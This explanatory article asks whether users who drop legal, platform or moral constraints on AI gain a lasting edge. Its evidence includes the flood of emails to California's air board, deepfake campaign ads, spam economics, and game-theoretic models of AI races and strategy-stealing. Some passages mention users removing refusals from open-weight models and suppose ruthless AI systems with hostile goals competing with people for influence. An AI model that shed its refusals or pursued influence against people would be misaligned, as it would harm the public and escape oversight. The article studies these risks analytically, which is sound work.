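# Do the least constrained users of AI gain an advantage?

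## What it means to use AI with fewer constraints

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can now write letters, produce convincing images and video, and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The people and organisations that use them differ in what they are willing to do with them. One election campaign will publish a deepfake (synthetic audio or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not), while its opponent refuses to. One lobbying firm will send a regulator thousands of letters in other people's names, while its rival sends only letters that supporters wrote themselves. Economists, philosophers and AI governance researchers have asked whether being less scrupulous gives an advantage in elections, markets and wars. If it does, restraint is a handicap, and all competitors are under pressure to give it up. If it does not, unscrupulous users may still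 do a great deal of damage, but their lack of scruples will not put them in charge.

A June 2025 vote in Southern California shows how hard it is to settle, even for one contest, whether the least constrained users of AI gain an advantage. The South Coast Air Quality Management District, which regulates air pollution in Orange County and large parts of Los Angeles, Riverside and San Bernardino counties, had worked for nearly two years on rules that would add fees starting at $100 for new gas furnaces and $50 for new gas water heaters. Its agenda items usually draw a handful of public comments, but this one drew more than 20,000 emails in opposition. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision* reported from public records that the emails came through CiviClick, a company that sells an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. The board rejected the rules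 by seven votes to five, and agency insiders said the emails had almost certainly influenced the decision. Supporters of the rules wrote in too. Earthjustice's *Tell SoCal regulators* urged the public to message the district, though press accounts describe no AI platform on that side.

Nobody can say whether the opponents won because they were less constrained. According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, district staff contacted roughly 175 of the senders and five answered. Two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they had not. That is alarming, but five answers cannot support an estimate for 20,000 emails, and the district never definitively concluded that AI had written them. CiviClick's chief executive described "grueling" outreach to more than half a million people, or about one message for every 25 people on the list. If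 most of the senders agreed to what went out under their names, the opponents organised better than the supporters but broke no rule that the supporters kept.

The rules also had many other opponents. The consultant who ran the email campaign counted almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups against them, and a federal prosecutor had warned the board of a legal challenge. Legal Planet's *Why Did SoCal Air Regulators Reject Clean Air Rules?* (2025), written days after the vote, describes the gas company, real estate interests and local officials complaining one after another of "forced electrification". The opponents did not win outright, since Floodlight's *California board hits pause on plan to phase out gas appliances* reported that the board then voted 7–4 to consider less strict options. The episode is therefore weak evidence that flooding a regulator with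 emails wins votes, though it is much better evidence that the regulator could not tell who had written to it.

### Deployers, constraints and advantage

A deployer is a person, firm, party, state or criminal group that uses an AI system, whether or not it built the system. The consultant in California was a deployer. A constraint is any limit on how a deployer uses AI. It may come from law, a platform's rules, a contract, the model's refusals or the deployer's principles. The source matters because deployers escape each kind of constraint in a different way.

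AI use can be limited by laws, platform rules, contracts, the model's training and the user's own principles. Laws have exceptions, such as the one for "satire or parody" in New York's law on AI-made political media. 404 Media reported that Bruce Blakeman, a candidate for governor in 2026, seemed to be invoking that exception for an AI campaign video. Platforms can change their rules, and CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) describes how they have made AI-generated videos of public figures normal, though these were once off-limits. A model's developer can forbid impersonation in its terms of service and close the accounts of customers who ignore the ban, but the terms bind only its own customers, who can look for another supplier. Developers also train models to decline certain requests. If users drop their own principles, the only consequence is how their staff, supporters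 and customers respond.

Using AI with fewer constraints can draw public criticism. In October 2025 Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York posted, and quickly deleted, an AI-generated video in which criminals explained their support for his opponent, Zohran Mamdani. A spokesperson called it a draft that was "neither finished nor approved", according to TheWrap's *Cuomo Attacked for AI-Made Mamdani Ad With 'Racist' Imagery*. The criticism was a consequence of posting the video rather than a constraint, since it did not stop the campaign from posting it.

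An advantage is a gain in money, votes, territory or influence relative to rivals who keep the constraint, after subtracting all losses. A spammer who sends ten times as many messages but earns no more has no advantage. Neither does a company that profits from a faked endorsement but then loses more than that profit in court.

An AI user can escape one constraint and still face others, so "fewer constraints" does not describe a single scale. A criminal group that ignores the law still has to get its messages past an email provider. A government can rewrite the law but may still depend on a supplier whose model refuses the job. Any useful claim about unconstrained AI therefore has to specify which constraint the deployer dropped.

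### Adopting sooner, gaining more, ending up ahead

People who argue about ruthless users of AI tend to conflate three claims: that unrestrained actors adopt AI sooner, that they gain more from it, and that they end up ahead of restrained rivals. Evidence of early adoption is easy to find, and people often present it as proof that these actors end up ahead.

Cuomo's first advertisement of the general election used AI to depict him driving a subway train and washing skyscraper windows. Mamdani replied, in a comment reprinted by Gizmodo, that "maybe a fake Cuomo is better than the real one". Mamdani won in November, but he had already beaten Cuomo in the Democratic primary in June, before the advertisement appeared. Mocking an AI advertisement also did not commit him to avoiding AI. Cuomo's loss therefore does not show that candidates gain an advantage by using AI with more restraint.

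Those who gain more from a tactic may also not stay ahead, because rivals can copy it. The security technologist Schneier describes an example in *Is AI Good for Democracy?*. When the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on internet regulation in 2017, broadband providers orchestrated millions of fraudulent comments against it, and one 19-year-old college student responded with millions of his own in favour. Both sides used software that was primitive by present standards.

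*Competitively irresponsible* (Polborn, 2025) sharpens this point with an economic model in which players compete for a prize through activity that also creates danger. In equilibrium, they all choose the same level of activity, even when they value the prize differently, and the most reckless player alone determines whether a given level is an equilibrium. One reckless competitor can therefore set everyone's level of activity without getting ahead of the others. This is bad for society, but it is not the outcome the third claim predicts.

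The claim that the least constrained users gain *systematically* is stronger still. It is true only if the pattern appears across different kinds of contest and persists after rivals and defenders have responded. Schneier surveys AI arms races in courts, academic journals, hiring and public consultation, and writes that any one side's advantage will "likely be temporary".

Public bodies have begun to respond to AI-generated submissions. In April 2026, the Irish office that hears appeals over requests for environmental information stopped accepting them by email and now takes them only through its website or by post. Officials there had complained of long, error-filled AI submissions, according to TheStory.ie's *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026). California went further with SB 1159, which, as introduced, would let public agencies ignore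 AI-generated comments. The legislative tracker page *SB 1159* (GovBuddy, 2026) records that the bill became law on 30 September 2026.

Some defences predate AI. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, point out that US administrative law does not require federal agencies to consider how many comments they receive, and emphasises the substance of distinct arguments. Where officials follow that rule, sending many near-identical messages has little effect. But they may not always follow it, and the elected and appointed members of a regional air board are free to consider the number of messages.

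None of this shows that the responses work. An Irish official said that anyone could paste AI text into the web form, and the €50 fee for each appeal may do more to deter bulk filing than the form does. Responses also come late. California's law came nearly sixteen months after the air board's vote and does not reopen it. A temporary advantage matters less in a contest that repeats every week than in an election, a war or a one-time regulatory decision, where the winner may keep the gains long after the tactic stops working.

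Flooding officials with automated comments can silence honest participants even when it persuades nobody, and so can the barriers that officials put up against it. In testimony that CalMatters transcribed, Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who wrote SB 1159, described to colleagues a town with 48 hours to find three or four genuine commenters among 30,000 automated ones. Irish officials worried that barriers would exclude people who are not "tech savvy".

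### What the technology changes

People were writing fraudulent letters and doctoring pictures long before AI, which has mostly made both cheaper. A model can draft a letter for a fraction of a cent, and images, cloned voices and short videos cost little more. Organisers of mass campaigns once had to choose between sending many identical messages, which officials could easily dismiss, and sending a few good ones. Software can now vary and personalise every message. Honest people benefit as well. *SB 1159* (2026), a bill analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, credits generative AI with helping individuals draft comments. Schneier cites a 2025 estimate that people were already using AI assistance for a fifth of public submissions to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

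As well as producing content cheaply, AI can act as an agent, which takes a goal and works towards it through many steps, such as searching the web, writing and running code, filling in forms and sending messages. Agents can now work through tasks that would take a skilled person hours or days. Large deceptions used to need many helpers, who could refuse, leak or quit. Forethought's *The good, the bad and the ugly* argues that the worse an attempt to distort public beliefs became, the fewer people were willing to help, and that automated labour weakens this restraint. The argument is plausible, but it is a forecast based on historical parallels, not measurements.

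How much a model's refusals constrain a deployer depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on computers belonging to its developer or to a company the developer has licensed. Customers send requests over the internet, so the developer can train the model to refuse some of them, watch for abuse and cut off accounts. Users sometimes get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse, but the developer still has repeated chances to intervene.

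Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour. Its maker cannot enforce limits on its use, and no one can recall the copies. The model may refuse harmful requests when it is released, but people with modest skill and equipment can alter it so that it stops refusing. A deployer who is content with an open-weight model can therefore choose whether to keep the refusals.

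Removing a constraint on an AI gives the deployer more output, but the deployer still has to get past email filters, bank fraud departments and sceptical voters. A lack of output may not have been what held the operation back, though much loose talk about unrestrained AI assumes it was.

### Three views of where this leads

The best-known statement of the pessimistic view, Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), predates these tools. It describes "multipolar traps", competitions in which someone finds a way to sacrifice a shared value for an advantage, and everyone else must follow or lose. Alexander names the process after Moloch, an ancient god to whom worshippers supposedly sacrificed children. In one of his examples, a coffee plantation discovers a pesticide that raises yields but sickens customers. If customers do not know and regulators have not caught up, growers who refuse to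 spray lose business to those who do. Alexander thinks spare resources, physical limits and the need to please customers and voters have so far restrained such competition. He expects advancing technology to weaken these protections, leaving coordination through enforceable agreements as the only lasting remedy.

The essay concludes that the ruthless gain only a temporary advantage, though readers often take it as proof that they win. The first growers to spray profit and the holdouts go under, but once every survivor sprays, nobody has an edge and the customers are still sick. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*, criticizes the essay for not separating two problems. In negative-sum competition, every participant ends up worse off than under an available agreement, so all of them have a reason to sign it. The harder problem is a failure of the strategy-stealing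 assumption, the claim that actors with good values can use any strategy for gaining influence that other actors can use. If some winning strategies are open only to the unscrupulous, an agreement will not appeal to them, because they benefit from the competition.

Optimists reply that people mostly avoid these traps, because customers abandon sellers who cheat them, courts punish fraud, and defenders learn. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, the blogger Zvi reviews Alexander's examples and finds that coffee is not regularly poisoned, that most communities get most people to contribute, and that most countries spend a tolerable share of their income on arms. Alexander's argument requires nearly perfect competition, with identical products and fully informed buyers, which is rare in real markets. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* adds that the pessimistic conclusion depends on assuming people are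 entirely selfish, and that assuming they are 95% selfish is enough to change it.

The record so far favours the optimists, but it does not show what prevented the disasters that did not happen. We need to know that to judge whether cheap AI removes the protection. The past is a poor guide if cheating was limited by the labour it required, but it may be a good one if courts and reputations prevented the disasters. Zvi does not expect the argument to hold against artificial general intelligence or any other very powerful optimising process.

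On the remaining view, the answer depends on the setting. Carlsmith doubts that competitiveness has a single measure, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. Forethought thinks AI's effect on public understanding "could go either way", because unequal access to the best systems favours abuse while better tools for checking claims work against it. The number of competitors can also matter. In Polborn's model, two rivals are enough to create the danger, but adding more, surprisingly, makes them less reckless.

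The view that the advantage depends on the setting fits the mixed evidence best, but it is also the easiest to hold without much thought, because it can explain any outcome after the fact. It is useful only if people specify in advance which features of a setting make dropping a constraint advantageous.

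## How to work out whether dropping a constraint pays

You can largely predict whether dropping a constraint will give an advantage in a contest by answering five questions beforehand.

1. How much would the forbidden tactic bring in if nobody reacted to it? This is the gross gain, g.
2. What share of that gain will rivals and defenders cancel? This is matching, m, which runs from 0 (nobody responds) to 1 (the responses wipe out the gain).
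3. How much more does the tactic cost than the permitted way of doing the same job? This is the added cost, c.
4. How likely is it that someone catches the deployer, and how much does the deployer then lose? These are the probability p and the loss L.
5. How much does the deployer lose when customers, allies or suppliers turn away? This is r.

The answers fit into one line:

net advantage = g(1 − m) − c − pL − r

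The formula is only a way to keep the five questions separate, so that people don't treat the answer to one as the answer to all five. It does not come from the economics literature, nobody has tested it, and several of its terms are hard to measure.

Suppose a firm is considering faked endorsements that would bring in $10,000 if nobody reacted. Rivals and the platform cancel 40% of that, which leaves $6,000. Producing the endorsements costs $1,000. There is a 10% chance that a regulator catches the firm and takes $30,000, an expected loss of $3,000, and suspicious customers take away business worth another $1,000. The firm comes out ahead by $1,000. If the chance of being caught doubles to 20% and nothing else changes, the expected loss rises to $6,000 and the firm comes out behind by $2,000.

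In most real cases nobody knows all the terms, so it helps to work out how far each one would have to move to change the answer. The firm's advantage disappears if p rises from 10% to a little over 13%, if L rises from 30 to 40, if r rises from 1 to 2, or if m rises from 0.4 to 0.5. An analyst who cannot tell whether rivals will cancel 40% or 60% of the gain therefore does not know whether the tactic gives the firm an advantage, even if the other figures are exact.

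Customers often leave when they read that a regulator has fined someone, and it is easy to count that loss in both L and r. L covers losses that follow from getting caught, such as fines, closed accounts and customers who leave over the scandal. The term r covers people who notice the tactic and dislike it, even if no one ever proves or punishes anything.

L is also the deployer's own loss, which may be much smaller than the harm it does. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies a firm that earns 1 if its AI product is safe and pays a liability L if it is unsafe. In the simplest version, the firm releases the product whenever the chance of harm is below 1/(1 + L), so if the liability is nine times the profit, the firm releases only when that chance is below 10%. Harm to society affects the decision only through the part the firm has to pay for. A tactic can therefore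 benefit its user even if the harm to the public is many times larger than that benefit.

In the same model, a deployer may try a tactic that fails the single-round test. If the firm can withdraw the product after one accident, and a second period matters to it as much as the first, it will accept up to an 18% chance of harm, because a safe product keeps earning while an unsafe one causes a loss only once. A spammer who can abandon a trick the day it stops working is in a similar position.

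### Which terms AI changes

AI most reliably lowers c. This changes little in the worked example, where c was only 1, but it matters a great deal for tactics that labour costs used to rule out. If faking the endorsements had cost 8, the firm would have lost 6 by trying. With AI doing the work for almost nothing, it would gain about 2. New abuses are therefore likely to be tactics that people already knew about but found too laborious.

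Dropping a constraint raises the gross gain only if output was the limiting step, the one that caps an operation's return however easy the other steps become. For example, sending a regulator ten times as many letters helps only if officials consider how many they receive.

The value of p could rise or fall. Fewer human helpers means fewer leaks, but a large volume of similar text gives investigators more to compare. Switching from a hosted model to an open-weight one avoids the developer's monitoring but does not remove the similarities. L depends mainly on courts, regulators and platforms, although a per-victim penalty will grow with the operation's reach. The value of r depends on whether people notice the tactic and mind it, and no general answer covers voters, shoppers and military allies.

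AI can raise both the gross gain, g, and the share of it lost to other people's responses, m. Rivals can buy the same tools, and defenders can use them to sort, compare and filter what arrives. Suppose AI doubles the gross gain in the example from 10 to 20, but the responses raise m from 0.4 to 0.7. The deployer keeps 20 × 0.3 = 6, the same as before. If m reaches 0.8, the deployer keeps only 4 and loses money overall.

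There are examples of this but no good measurements. The student who answered the broadband industry's fake comments with more fake comments showed how easily a rival can copy the tactic, and California's law on AI-generated comments is an attempt to cancel the gain. Neither case gives a figure for m, so an analyst has to estimate m separately in each setting.

### When rivals can copy the tactic

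The best-known argument for expecting restrained actors to keep up comes from the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who was considering a much larger contest. In his example, ruthless AI systems with goals hostile to ours control 1% of the world's resources, and people control the other 99%. Christiano divides the 99% into 99 coalitions, each as large as the ruthless group. If each coalition can do whatever the ruthless group does, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence, and people as a whole should keep 99% of it.

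The strategy-stealing assumption is that each coalition can copy the ruthless group. In Christiano's version, the coalitions need to capture only *flexible* influence, which they can use for any purpose later, because people do not yet know what they will want in the long run. Carlsmith illustrates the assumption with a utilitarian competing against an AI that wants only to make paperclips. The two behave identically while they gather resources and differ only in what they finally build.

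Copying works best for gathering resources, since money is equally useful whoever holds it. It works less well for tactics that depend on a group's size. Favouring partners who share your values is a good strategy for a majority but a poor one for a tiny minority, so majorities can copy minorities more easily than the reverse. Christiano points out that a majority can also stop the minority instead of copying it.

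Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and concludes that it is not strictly true but is close enough to serve as a default. Some, such as the possibility that we live in a simulation, have no bearing on spam or elections, but others apply quite well to restrained actors.

The most obvious constraint is a matter of principle. Carlsmith notes that one competitor may be willing to lie, cheat and steal when the other is not. For example, a candidate who refuses to publish deepfakes cannot respond to an opponent's deepfake with another.

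Restrained actors also have more to protect. People who care whether the world survives cannot credibly threaten to destroy it. In one of Christiano's examples, 1% of the agents make that threat and demand an even split with the other 99%, who cannot credibly do the same. Agents who do not mind a disaster can also take risks that a careful rival must avoid. Christiano doubts that this matters much for human extinction, because he thinks extinction is far easier to cause deliberately than by accident. That reasoning does not apply to smaller gambles, such as releasing an untested product, where many actors may well be reckless.

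People accept some messages more readily than others. If a simple falsehood spreads better than a complicated truth, the people spreading it have a tactic that others can't match by telling the truth more often.

Most restrained actors want things other than winning, so they put only part of their resources into it. If the ruthless 1% puts everything into gaining influence, while everyone else puts in a tenth of what they have, the 1% ends up with roughly 10% of the influence. This is the most likely failure in ordinary competition, because the unscrupulous side only has to care about fewer things and doesn't have to do anything forbidden.

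Secrecy and speed are also a problem for the assumption, because nobody can copy a tactic they do not know about, and a group that wins with a single surprise attack leaves no one able to copy it. Defenders of the assumption reply that it claims only that an equally good strategy is available, not that imitation is wise. That is a fair reading of the argument, but it does little to help whoever is attacked first.

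Even where copying fails, m can be above zero, because defence also counts as matching. A candidate who will not fake a video can still expose a fake one, sue over it, or warn voters to expect it. To estimate m for a tactic, an analyst has to ask whether a restrained rival can get the same effect by permitted means and, if not, whether anyone can reduce the effect. Ruthlessness gives a lasting advantage only where neither is possible.

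### When an agreement would help

Suppose two rival firms face the choice in the worked example, and whatever one gains from faked endorsements the other loses. If only one fakes them and nobody reacts, it gains 10, pays 5 in costs and expected losses, and ends up 5 ahead, while its rival ends up 10 behind. If both fake them, the gains cancel and each ends up 5 behind. Each firm therefore does better by faking, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

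In this example, a firm whose rival is already faking would lose 10 by holding back and 5 by copying, so copying pays. The formula can mislead such a firm because it gives −5 with m = 1, which looks like a good reason to hold back. For that firm, g is the loss it would recover by copying.

Carlsmith would class this as negative-sum competition, like arms races, where both sides would rather keep small arsenals and spend the savings on something else. An enforceable ban would take both firms from −5 to 0, so both would want it to work, but commitments that each side can trust may be very hard to arrange.

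Now suppose that one firm's values rule out faking endorsements under any circumstances. Those values keep it 5 behind its rival, which has no reason to sign a ban that would close the gap.

The restrained firm could in principle pay its rival to stop, since it would gain 10 from a ban that costs the rival only 5. This might work with a rival that just wants money, although it rewards the threat, invites others to make the same one, and relies on a promise from a firm that fakes endorsements. It would not work in Carlsmith's extreme case of agents with "locust-like" value systems, which want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. The paperclip maker would agree to call off such a wasteful race to save resources for paperclips, but the locust would refuse because all it wants is to grow and consume.

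When holding certain values is a competitive disadvantage, the usual remedy is to prevent more competitive rivals from arising or from growing large enough to matter. Carlsmith finds this frightening but thinks the best futures may require a good deal of it. An authority strong enough to do this could become tyrannical or end experimentation and growth altogether.

All this is openly speculative, and the locust case depends on facts about conflict in space that nobody knows. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave defenders about an 80% chance of having the advantage there, and that advantage would make locusts much less dangerous. Carlsmith also warns against treating the success of liberal societies as proof that decent arrangements are the strongest, as people sometimes do, because those societies have competed well for only about a century and few arrangements have been tried in that time.

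Unlike locusts, spammers, campaign consultants and most governments want money, votes or territory, so penalties and payments can change what they do. We can tell which of Carlsmith's two problems a setting presents by asking whether the least constrained party would sign an enforceable agreement that bound everybody. If it would, the task is to make the agreement enforceable; otherwise, somebody has to raise p, L or m against that party's will.

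### What a race does to caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show how competition can make teams less cautious even when none is especially ruthless. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster.

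Success is worth 1 to the winner and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, so a team does not care who wins if e is 0, and losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster if e is 1. When μ is high, skill decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

A team that cuts its precautions slightly becomes a little more likely to win, but a win becomes a little more likely to end in disaster. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these pressures balance at a safety level of μ/(en), where n is the number of teams, or at total safety if that figure exceeds 1. Adding teams lowers the safety level because a team with many rivals will probably not win, so the danger it adds by cutting precautions seldom takes effect, while the benefit of edging ahead is as large as ever.

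Knowledge makes matters worse. With μ = 2 and e = 1, the model's formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak takes risks. A leader that can see a rival close behind takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Lowering enmity (e) to 0.5 reduces the figures for five teams to 20%, 44% and 45%. More teams mean more danger, with one exception. When skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take risks, and a larger field makes a weak winner less likely. With μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

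The most capable team wins in all three cases, so cutting corners makes the victory more dangerous without changing who wins. The model therefore describes negative-sum competition, and people misread it when they cite it as evidence that the reckless beat the careful.

The model is also a rather poor fit for many of the settings in which people now use AI. The disaster in the model hurts the team that caused it, whereas spammers do not share their victims' losses. The model contains no customers, courts or defenders, so nothing corresponds to r, and rivals respond only by cutting corners themselves. All the teams are equally willing to sacrifice safety, so the model cannot show what happens to one that refuses. Each team also chooses only once, so teams cannot observe and respond to one another's choices.

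Later models relax these assumptions, and the results change. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep advancing a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too. If they find out slowly enough, both may race until disaster strikes. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) similarly finds that when firms can pause and restart, restraint is harder to sustain if they can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

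These results seem to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowledge of rivals increases the danger. The difference is mostly due to whether teams move once or repeatedly. In a single move, learning that a rival is close can only tempt a team to cut corners. Over many moves, it also lets the team match a rival's restraint and threaten a rival that cheats. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, which models states competing over a dangerous military technology, also finds that information about rivals has two opposing effects. One is that states may discover they are far apart and compete less. Even in the repeated case, transparency is not always good. Fudenberg and Koh find that when firms trust each other only moderately, quicker detection can tempt each to wait for the other to stop first.

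In most of the newer models, more competitors make a race more dangerous. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a critical number, firms race to build artificial general intelligence even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them. But the result depends on how an economist sets up the contest. In Polborn's earlier model, adding rivals beyond two made the rivals less reckless.

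Restraint by a single competitor may not achieve much. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an illustrative calculation in which three racing laboratories get through a dangerous period of AI development in 18 months. A common rule on how much computing power they devote to research would stretch that period to 69 months. If one laboratory adopts the slower pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way. The calculation also implies that an agreement to audit safety without limiting speed, such as the accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026, would not slow the race. These numbers should not carry much weight, because Gan assumes the racing speed and then works out how strongly the laboratories must want to win to choose it.

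The models differ on who is most likely to cut corners. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) have two states choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. If both fear disaster enough, both pause, and if they are evenly matched and fear it less, both race. But under some conditions the leader pauses out of caution while the laggard races, hoping to overtake it. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, when the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up. To predict which competitor will drop a constraint first, a reader therefore needs to know how hostile the rivals are and how far apart they are, and can't assume it will be the one behind.

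Competition does not always make firms rush. Choi and colleagues find that firms rush an AI product to market when moving first brings a lasting share of customers. But if a rival's release would reveal whether the technology is safe, and a firm's own tests would not, each firm may wait for the other to take the risk. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that people may overestimate the benefits of racing, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race too.

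There is little evidence about how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants, who repeatedly chose between a safe option that moved them one step forward and an unsafe one that moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that each person's appetite for risk would matter, but neither prediction held up.

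The opponent's previous move did predict unsafe choices among the 338 participants. In the fuller statistical models, the odds of choosing the unsafe option were nearly twice as high after an opponent had just done so. People who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their planned tests had failed, so the findings need to be replicated. Also, unlike in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a player's risks threatened only that player. Still, the experiment somewhat supports the idea that one competitor's recklessness spreads to others, and it suggests that raising the penalty does less to prevent this than one might hope.

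### Errors that distort the answer

Mathematical models can help identify which terms matter, but the values of those terms have to come from records of real operations, and those records are misleading in predictable ways.

Investigators can describe only the operations they find. In the worked example, a firm gains 4 if it escapes the regulator and loses 26 if it is caught. If the regulator catches one firm in ten, firms gain 1 on average. Someone who studied only prosecutions would conclude that the tactic ruins everyone who tries it, and someone who listened only to successful operators would miss the losses. The operations investigators find may also be the clumsy ones, in which case they understate what the tactic can do. A random check avoids the problem because it does not depend on anyone having noticed something wrong. The California air district's attempt to contact people whose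 names appeared on its emails was the right kind of check, but it got far too few replies.

Another common mistake is to infer effect from volume. A count of messages, fake accounts or videos measures what a deployer put in, so it is better evidence about c than about g. A claim about advantage also requires knowing how many people saw the material and how many then paid, voted or decided differently. Large numbers are especially poor evidence now that AI has made them cheap to produce, because a million messages no longer show that someone with money thought the tactic worth paying for.

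A deployer who used a tactic and won may have won for other reasons. The air board's vote is an example, since the emails were far from the only pressure on the board. Likewise, Cuomo may have lost for reasons other than his AI advertising, so his defeat doesn't show that such advertising fails. To judge a tactic's effect, researchers need to compare the result with what would have happened without it. They can sometimes do this by showing the material to some people and not to others. When they can't, a comparison with a set of similar contests in which nobody used the tactic is much better evidence than a single striking case.

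Loss figures from companies that sell fraud detection or security software need particular care, because these products are easier to sell when the threat looks large. The figures may be accurate, and the company may have data that nobody else can get. But the reader should check whether it counted attempts or completed thefts, whether it subtracted money that victims recovered, and whether its customers resemble everyone else. Banks and platforms may have the opposite motive, since large losses embarrass them. An estimate that a security company and a bank agree on is more reliable than either one's figure alone.

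Finally, an analyst can stop measuring too soon. Suppose the firm with the faked endorsements repeats the tactic for three months, with a gross gain of 10 and expected costs of 5 each month. Nobody responds in the first month, but rivals and defenders cancel 40% of the gain in the second and 80% in the third. The firm gains 5, then 1, then loses 3. A study that ended after one month would report a large advantage, and one that covered only the third would report that the tactic does not work. Deployers adapt as well, so a defence that cancels 80% of the gain one month may cancel less the next. Because m changes over time, every estimate of it needs a date. In an election, the relevant m is the share of the gain that rivals and defenders can cancel before voting ends.

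## Finding the step that limits profit in spam and phishing

Spam is a good place to apply the formula because researchers have measured what a campaign sold and traced where the money went. Spammers were breaking the law long before AI. They send unsolicited messages through hijacked computers, often to advertise counterfeit goods. If cheap output were enough to give an advantage, they would have had one for decades. Phishers use the same channel but make their money by posing as someone the reader trusts in order to get a password or a payment.

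### From the email to the parcel

A spammer needs a list of addresses, machines to send from, a way past the filters and a reader who clicks. After the click, someone has to run a website, take the order, collect a card payment and deliver the goods. Most spammers leave this work to an affiliate programme, a business that runs the shop and pays them a commission, typically 30–50% of each sale.

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, traced the whole route from spam email to delivery by placing orders. One order began in October 2010 with an email advertising Viagra, sent by a botnet (a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely). The link used a web address from a Russian registrar and led to a shop hosted in Brazil. The checkout page was hosted in Turkey, and a bank in Azerbaijan collected the payment. The tablets arrived from Chennai, India,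 ten days later.

To find the limiting step, an analyst has to estimate how much profit would rise if a step cost nothing or worked twice as well, and how long the spammer would need to replace it if someone took it away. The step at which most messages drop out may not be the limiting one, because if sending is cheap, a spammer can make up for those losses by sending more.

### What a million messages earned

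*Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) gives the best answer to the question about profit. It studied a botnet called Storm, whose operators sent instructions to their spamming machines through other infected computers. The researchers infected eight machines of their own, which Storm then used as relays, and altered the instructions passing through them. The spam still went out, but its links led to harmless copies of the advertised sites. The copy of Storm's online pharmacy recorded what visitors put in their baskets and showed an error message when they tried to pay.

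Over 26 days in spring 2008, the pharmacy campaign produced these results:

| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 347,590,389 | – |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82,700,000 | 1 in 4 |
| Visits to the shop | 10,522 | 1 in 7,860 |
| Attempts to buy | 28 | 1 in 376 |

The 28 baskets were worth $2,731.88, so each million messages brought in $7.86. Kanich and colleagues counted every attempt to buy as a sale, which is generous because some cards would have failed, but they could not count repeat orders. They warn strongly against applying their conversion rate to other campaigns, and 28 sales is a small sample.

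Even so, the measurement was much better than earlier claims, such as an IBM employee's widely quoted statement that Storm's spam earned "millions and millions of dollars every day". The researchers estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the botnet. Scaling up from that share gave the pharmacy campaign revenue of roughly $9,500 on days when it was active, or about $3.5 million a year if it ran continuously. The affiliate programme would have kept around half.

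Spammers could reportedly hire someone to send a million messages for a little under $80. If they also paid a writer $500 for the text of this campaign, which sent 348 million messages, the writing would cost $1.44 per million.

| Per million messages | Paid writer | Free writing |
|---|---|---|
| Spammer's half of the sales | $3.93 | $3.93 |
| Sending | −$80.00 | −$80.00 |
| Writing | −$1.44 | $0.00 |
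| Result | −$77.51 | −$76.07 |

If the writing were free, the spammer would lose only very slightly less money. Better writing could help more, since doubling the conversion rate would add $3.93 per million messages, but the spammer would still lose more than $70 per million. At that price for sending, the conversion rate would have to rise about twentyfold for the campaign to break even.

Storm kept sending pharmacy spam anyway, which suggests that somebody was making money. Kanich and colleagues think the botnet's operators ran the campaign themselves and so avoided the market price for sending, which would have made it unprofitable for a spammer who had to pay it. Their main expense would have been the labour of building and maintaining the botnet, which the researchers guess cost about as much as two or three good programmers. A $500 writing bill, spread over everything the botnet sent,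 would have cost them about two cents per million messages.

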